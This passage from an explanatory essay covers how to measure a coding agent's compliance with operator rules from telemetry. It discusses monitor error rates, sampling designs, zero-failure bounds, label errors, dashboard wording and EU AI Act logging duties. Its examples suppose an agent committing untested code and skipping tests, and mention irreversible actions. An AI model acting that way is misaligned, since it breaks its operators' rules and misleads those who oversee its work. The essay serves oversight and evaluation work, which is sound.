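The shop could make the same mistake when it changes models. If the new agent's tests finish faster and the monitor's specificity falls to 94%, the corrected violation rate will rise from 2.0% to 3.3% even though the agent is no worse. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model, reporting them with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the error rates look bad. Since a validation can also become outdated for other reasons, the safest choice for the shop is to draw a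 fresh random sample and use PPI++.

Even a good correction may not improve on using the human labels alone. On the chatbot votes that Lee and colleagues studied, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their criterion, the shop's monitor would need a specificity of about 99.1% for the correction to help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy for teams with very few labels. It restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which reduces the variance but adds a small bias.

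### Letting the monitor choose the sample

The team can get much more from the monitor by using it to decide which sessions to label. Suppose it randomly selects 150 of the 650 flagged sessions and 350 of the 9,350 unflagged ones. It finds 37 violations in the first group and one in the second. It then weights each group by its share of all sessions:

0.065 × 37/150 + 0.935 × 1/350 = 1.6% + 0.3% = 1.9%

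The margin is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need more than 1,200 labels to match it. The gain comes from concentrating labels where the outcome is most uncertain, while still giving every session a known chance of selection.

The second group is still the weak point. Each violation found there stands for about 27 sessions, and the 350 labels have a 22% chance of containing none. The estimate would then be 1.6%, but the team should not conclude that the monitor catches every violation.

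*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system of this kind for online content, which has run for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content that broke a policy. Each day, the system uses a model's scores to make risky or widely seen items more likely to be sampled, then corrects the estimate for the unequal chances of selection. This removes bias from the selection but not from the labels, which come from a language model checked against a set of trusted examples.

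### When the sample is clean

Suppose the team checks 300 randomly chosen sessions directly and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* sessions without a violation, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof of safety.

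The 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate. If the team used it to plan next month's work, it would expect 100 violations in 10,000 sessions after seeing none. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such caution can backfire in later calculations. They prefer to combine the clean sample with what is already known about the rate. For the shop, that might be the previous model's violation rate, if the team has reason to think the new model is similar.

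Samples with no failures are also little use for comparing models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 test runs of a model typically produce no failure. This puts the rate below 0.15%, but if two models both get this result, it doesn't show which one fails less often. To estimate a 2% violation rate to within a quarter of its value, the team would need about 3,000 random labels. For a 0.2% rate, it would need about 31,000.

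### Sessions that fail together

The rule of three assumes the sessions are independent, but sessions from one project share a rule file, a test setup and often a developer. If the test command in one project is broken, the agent may skip the tests in every session there and in none elsewhere.

Failures can be spread unevenly across tasks. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran business tasks repeatedly and found damage in 4 of 32 runs of a task involving a change request, but none in more than a dozen other tasks, each run 8 or 16 times. However, eight clean runs are still compatible with a damage rate of up to 37%.

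Suppose a company takes 300 sessions from 30 projects, ten from each. If ρ is the correlation between two sessions from the same project, the sample is worth as much as a smaller number of independent sessions:

300 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between sessions in the same project, 300 clean sessions count as about 107 independent ones, so they put the rate below roughly 2.8% instead of 1%. If all the sessions in a project always had the same outcome, the 300 would be equivalent to only 30 independent sessions.

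Choosing sessions at random from the whole month avoids this problem for claims about that month, because every session has the same chance of selection. But the clustering still matters for claims about next month or about projects that did not exist when the team took the sample. For those claims, the number of projects in the sample may matter more than the number of sessions.

### Errors in the labels

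So far we have assumed that the direct labels are perfect, as Lee and colleagues do with human labels. But people and scripts make mistakes, and even small error rates matter when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sessions contain violations, and the reviewer overlooks 10% of these and wrongly reports a violation in 1% of compliant sessions, perhaps because the agent ran the tests through an unfamiliar command. The reviewer would make 180 correct reports and 98 false ones. This would give an estimated violation rate of 2.8%, and labelling more sessions would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

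If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, they also make the monitor look worse than it is. The monitor will flag 80% of the 180 real violations but only 5% of the 98 cases the reviewer wrongly labelled as violations, so its apparent sensitivity will be 54%. If the reviewer and the monitor tend to make the same mistakes, the monitor can look better than it is.

Rechecking every reported violation would remove most of the false reports and take little work, since a random sample of 500 sessions would contain only about 14 reported violations. Finding overlooked violations requires rechecking the sessions marked compliant. Overlooked violations also raise the upper bound that the rule of three gives for the violation rate. If reviewers catch only 80% of violations, 300 apparently clean sessions give an upper bound of about 1.25% rather than 1%.

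### Choosing sessions and estimating a rate

A monitor can help with triage, the choice of which sessions to review, even if it isn't good enough to estimate a rate. The shop's team would find about five violations in 20 flagged sessions, but probably none in 20 random ones. Triage requires only that violations be more common among flagged sessions than elsewhere, by enough to justify running the monitor. Even a monitor with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90% would nearly triple the number of violations found per session read.

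The main risk in triage is that the missed violations are all of the same kind. A team that fixes only what it finds in flagged sessions may see its alarms fall while violations hidden by slow builds continue. Reading some sessions at random protects against this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether researchers understand AI-assisted work, recommends selecting a portion of its audits by random or stratified sampling so that trends are meaningful. It calculates that if 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At the shop's 2% rate, a 99% chance would require reading 228 random sessions.

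To estimate a rate from the alarms alone, the team needs to know the monitor's error rates to within a fraction of a point, and those rates must not have changed since the team measured them. Telemetry can't establish either condition. With labels from a random sample, the estimate is sound however good or bad the monitor is, and a better monitor only reduces the number of labels needed. If the shop could raise its specificity from 95% to 99%, PPI++ would make 500 labels as informative as about 930, instead of 604. Premise 6 can therefore be true at the shop, but only if the team keeps checking compliance directly.

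The team also has to record why it checked each session. Suppose it reads 400 flagged sessions for triage and 100 random ones for estimation, then puts all the results in one spreadsheet without noting which is which. About 100 of the 500 sessions would contain a violation, so a rate calculated from all of them would be about 20%, ten times the true rate.

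## What a monitor based on telemetry can claim

Most people in a company act on a line on a dashboard, such as "agent compliance: 98%", and never see the traces or statistics behind it. The wording of that line matters because the same telemetry can support one claim but not another that sounds almost the same.

### Six claims

The table lists six claims that the shop's team might make about its agent, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

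| Claim | Evidence required | The monitor may print | It may not print |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains these calls | The log, and a note of what the export covers | "The export recorded three Bash calls, one Read and one Edit." | "The agent tested its change." |
| Tool use has changed | A baseline, and the usual variation between months | "Read's share of calls rose from 20% in August to 60% in September." | "The agent has become less reliable." |
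| This session broke this rule | An agreed reading of the rule, and the events that decide it | "At 10:03:37 the agent committed the edit from 10:02:41 with no full test run in between." | "The agent commits untested code." |
| The agent keeps this rule at this rate | Direct labels for a random sample of occasions | "The agent ran the tests before about 98% of commits (96% to 99%, from 500 checked at random)." | "93.5% of sessions were compliant." |
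| The agent keeps this rule because of the instruction | The same tasks with and without the rule | "On our test tasks, the rule raised compliance from 85% to 90%." | "The agent runs the tests because AGENTS.md tells it to." |
| The agent follows its instructions | Good evidence on every important rule, and on how far it carries over to new rules, tasks and models | "The agent kept each of the three rules we checked at least 95% of the time. We did not check the other two." | "The agent follows its instructions." |

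The top row is for an export that contains only tool names. If the export also included arguments and results, the monitor could report that the agent ran `pnpm test` and that all 212 tests passed.

A claim about a change in tool use needs to include the baseline and how unusual the change is. If Read's share had ranged from 15% to 65% over the past year, a share of 60% would not be unusual. Aegis's sample code prints "Tool distribution drifted" and the size of the change in nats, which is sound wording once someone adds the baseline. The post is less careful in its headings, where agents "fall off a cliff", although according to its text narrowing may be either decisive work or premature commitment.

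The six claims don't build on one another. A script that reads the arguments of Bash calls can show that a session broke the test rule. It needs no baseline and works whether or not the tool mix has changed, so checking a rule like this one doesn't require measuring drift first.

An alarm from an indirect monitor doesn't prove a violation. When the shop's team receives only names, times and durations, about one alarm in four is correct, so the monitor should print something like "No Bash call after the last edit lasted long enough for a full test run. About a quarter of such sessions break the rule." The forbidden 93.5% in the next row is the share of sessions in which the same monitor raised no alarm. The true compliance rate in that example is 98%. The range of 96% to 99% covers only sampling error, so the team should add what it knows about its reviewers' mistakes.

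The team can say that the rule caused an agent's behaviour only after comparing commits made with and without the rule, and even then the claim applies to few individual commits. The team should also report the margin of error. With 680 commits in each condition, the 95% confidence interval around a five-point effect runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Telemetry can't justify the last row's claim about a general tendency. The permitted sentence replaces it with a narrower claim and states what is missing.

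### How published studies word their claims

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers studied Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other companies run its models. The study is unusually open about its limits:

| Measure | Finding | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| How long Claude Code works before it stops | One turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 in late September | Faster models and subagents shorten turns, harder tasks lengthen them, and the users changed |
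| Human involvement in API calls | 73% of calls appear to have a person in the loop | Claude assigned the labels and sometimes saw a person where there was none, so this is an upper bound |
| Risk of each API call, from 1 to 10 | Most calls are low-risk | Claude's scores are for comparing calls, and some risky calls were probably tests |

Anthropic calls the length of a turn "an imperfect proxy for autonomy", but does so under the heading "Claude Code is working autonomously for longer". The data support only the narrower claim that the longest turns got longer, since the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

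The study also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic's staff intervened less often per session (3.3 times, down from 5.4) while success on their hardest tasks doubled. This is suggestive, though Claude judged the success. The study also compares its turn lengths with an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable, so the comparison adds little.

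None of the measures is a compliance rate, though they are easy to mistake for one. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Counting interruptions as violations would make the agent appear to behave worse for experts. Anthropic attributes the difference to experts no longer approving each action beforehand and instead stepping in when something needs correcting. The researchers also couldn't link separate API requests into sessions, so they could not have checked a rule about order in that data, such as running the tests before a commit.

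Some detectors measure less than their names suggest. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a detector of "persona drift", which Wang describes as a coding agent gradually forgetting the user's constraints or repeating mistakes the user has already pointed out. The detector compares the meaning of each message the user types with 25 sentences about good practice and 35 about known mistakes, and doesn't examine anything the agent does. The score is the message's average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. If the score is low enough, or if the message is very close to any one bad sentence, the software adds a warning to the model's context.

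An alert therefore means that the user's message resembles a description of a mistake. The detector would probably raise an alert if someone at the shop typed "just put the API key in the file", even if the agent refused. But a message like "fix the order page" contains nothing to detect, even if the agent then commits without running the tests.

Wang says the tested claim is about classifying prompts. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 100 prompts written for the test, but only after Wang added ten bad sentences based on its errors on those same prompts. In the abstract, Wang also reports 0.83 on messages from real sessions, but the section on that test describes the results as still to come. Even if confirmed, the 0.83 would measure how well the detector classifies prompts, because the labels describe the user's messages and not the agent's conduct.

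Wang separately tested the warning's effect on replies. Six models answered 20 risky prompts with and without the warning, and a seventh model scored the replies from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference well within chance. A monitor of this kind can justifiably report that a message resembles a mistake on its list, but not that the agent has drifted.

### What "no alarms" means

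The absence of an alarm is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a violation would have raised one. The shop's duration monitor raises no alarm in 95% of compliant sessions and 20% of sessions with a violation, so the absence of an alarm is 4.75 times as likely when the agent complied. If 2% of all sessions contain a violation, a session with no alarm has about a 0.4% chance of containing one.

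If the log is complete, including the commands run inside scripts, the absence of a prohibited action from it can be conclusive evidence that the agent complied. The team may then report, "The agent did not use npm in September."

For a rule that calls for judgement, a lack of alarms is often no evidence of compliance. No script at the shop checks whether the agent preferred the smallest change that fixes the cause, so that rule will produce no alarms however the agent behaves. The dashboard should mark it "not checked", because a green tick would falsely indicate compliance. A rule that never applied needs a separate label, "no occasions".

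When a log has gaps, the absence of an entry is evidence only about actions the log could have recorded. For example, if the log omits commands run inside setup scripts and shows no npm commands, the monitor should print "No npm commands outside setup scripts."

Whole sessions can also be missing. If a developer's laptop doesn't export telemetry, its sessions raise no alarms, and the dashboard shows no problems. The team can catch this by comparing the telemetry with another record, such as Git. Suppose Git contains 10,150 commits by the agent in September, and the telemetry contains 10,000. The team should report "No alarms in the logged sessions, which produced 10,000 commits. Another 150 commits came from sessions without a log."

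### One score for all the rules

Many dashboards combine the rules into one compliance score. Suppose that in a quieter month a script and the customer table give these results for four of the shop's five rules:

| Rule | Occasions | Kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file before editing it | 8,600 | 8,600 | 100% |
| Use pnpm, not npm | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| Never put customer data in a commit message | 400 | 400 | 100% |
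| Run the tests before every commit | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| All four | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% |

The agent scores 96% even though it has never run the tests before a commit, because edits are common and commits are rare. Averaging the four rates instead gives 75%. If every session contained one commit, the share of sessions without a violation would be 0%. All three figures are correct, and the dashboard's designer chooses which one to report.

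There are good reasons to report a single score. A company with 40 agents and 30 rules for each has 1,200 compliance rates a month, and nobody will read them all. If the company tested each rate for a change at the usual 5% significance level, about 60 would appear to have changed even if none had. An average varies less by chance, and it makes some use of rules that applied only two or three times. It also works well for comparing two versions of a rule file on the same tasks, because the mix of occasions on which the rules apply is then roughly fixed.

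In Wang's experiment, the overall effect of the warning was close to zero, but the judge scored four kinds of behaviour separately. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved by 0.071, which was statistically significant, while refusal of destructive actions fell by 0.027, a change that was not significant. Someone who saw only the average would have missed the possible improvement. But if the warning had no effect on any of four independent measures, at least one would still look significant about 19% of the time. The improvement would not pass the usual correction for four tests, so it is only a reason to run a larger experiment.

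The main argument against the single score is that good compliance with one rule can offset violations of another. Reading 8,600 files before editing them does not protect a customer whose name is in a commit message. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its reassuring averages. Only 0.8% of actions in its sample appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 tool calls.

A team can use an overall score to decide where to look, as long as the dashboard shows the lowest rate for any single rule next to it, as in "96% overall, lowest: tests before commit, 0 of 400". To assure a client that the agent kept a particular rule, the team should give the rate for that rule without the overall score.

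### What official texts ask of logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. For most systems it states these purposes but doesn't list what to record. Under the current text of Article 26, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations that use such a system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor its operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The EU AI Act's *Article 72* (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse performance data to check whether their systems still meet the Act's requirements. It is in a different chapter,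 and the general starting date under the EU AI Act's *Article 113* was 2 August 2026. But the rules that define most high-risk systems start later, so the practical effect of Article 72 until then is less clear.

Keeping these logs doesn't show that an agent followed its operator's instructions. A company could store every log for six months without comparing any of them with a rule. In the Act, "instructions for use" means information from the provider to the organisation that uses the system, not a file such as AGENTS.md. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient even for Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear delegation and oversight. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published a survey of the problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed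 AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which imposes no duties. The survey draws on three workshops and 87 papers and describes validated methods as "nascent". The unsolved problems it lists include detecting drift and logging across distributed systems.

### What a report should state

Since the law doesn't settle the wording, a team has to decide for itself what to publish with its figures. Here is a minimum for the shop's duration monitor:

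| Item | Entry for September |
|---|---|
| Rules covered | Run the tests before every commit |
| Rules not covered | The other four |
| Level of record | Tool names, times and durations, plus full traces for 500 sampled sessions |
| Completeness | The log covers 10,000 of the agent's 10,150 commits in Git |
| Baseline | August, with the same model and harness |
| Validation | 30 September 2026, on 500 random sessions with Claude Opus 5 |
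| Error rates | Sensitivity 80% (44% to 97%), specificity 95% (93% to 97%) |
| How often the rule applied | 10,000 times in the logged sessions |

These entries let a reader judge a claim without repeating the work. The range for sensitivity, for example, is so wide that if the month contained 200 violations, between 6 and 112 of them could be in unflagged sessions. The validation entry shows when the error rates may be out of date. If October's report lists a new model but a September validation, the error rates describe an agent that the shop no longer uses.

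It is easy to leave out the baseline and the number of occasions, as the developer in the Claude Code dispute did when making a claim about the rule file.

### Decisions that need only a modest claim

A monitor that can make only modest claims is still useful, because many decisions don't require proof of a violation. If the log shows no calls to the refund tool in 90 days, the shop can withdraw the agent's access to it. A call might be missing from the log, but restoring access takes a minute. If the mix of tools the agent uses changes suddenly after a harness update, that is reason enough to delay the update for the other teams and read twenty traces.

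A single proven violation is also enough to act on. When an agent commits untested code, the team can run the tests and undo the commit if they fail. If the team has promised a client that no customer's name ever appears in a commit message, one message containing a name is enough reason to withdraw the promise.

An imprecise estimate of how often a rule is broken can be enough to decide whether to enforce it. Suppose one untested commit in twenty breaks the shop, each failure causes ten hours of work, and a program that blocks untested commits would add 20 hours of waiting and maintenance a month. At the estimated rate of 2%, there are 200 untested commits a month, which cause ten failures and 100 hours of work. The failures would take 50 hours if the true rate were 1% and 200 hours if it were 4%. The program is worth installing in all three cases, so the team doesn't need a more precise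 estimate.

Other decisions need a stronger claim. Before the owner lets the agent work without review on a new project with new rules, it would help to know whether the agent follows instructions in general, and counting tool calls cannot establish that. The owner can still have the harness block seriously harmful actions and have a person review the rest.
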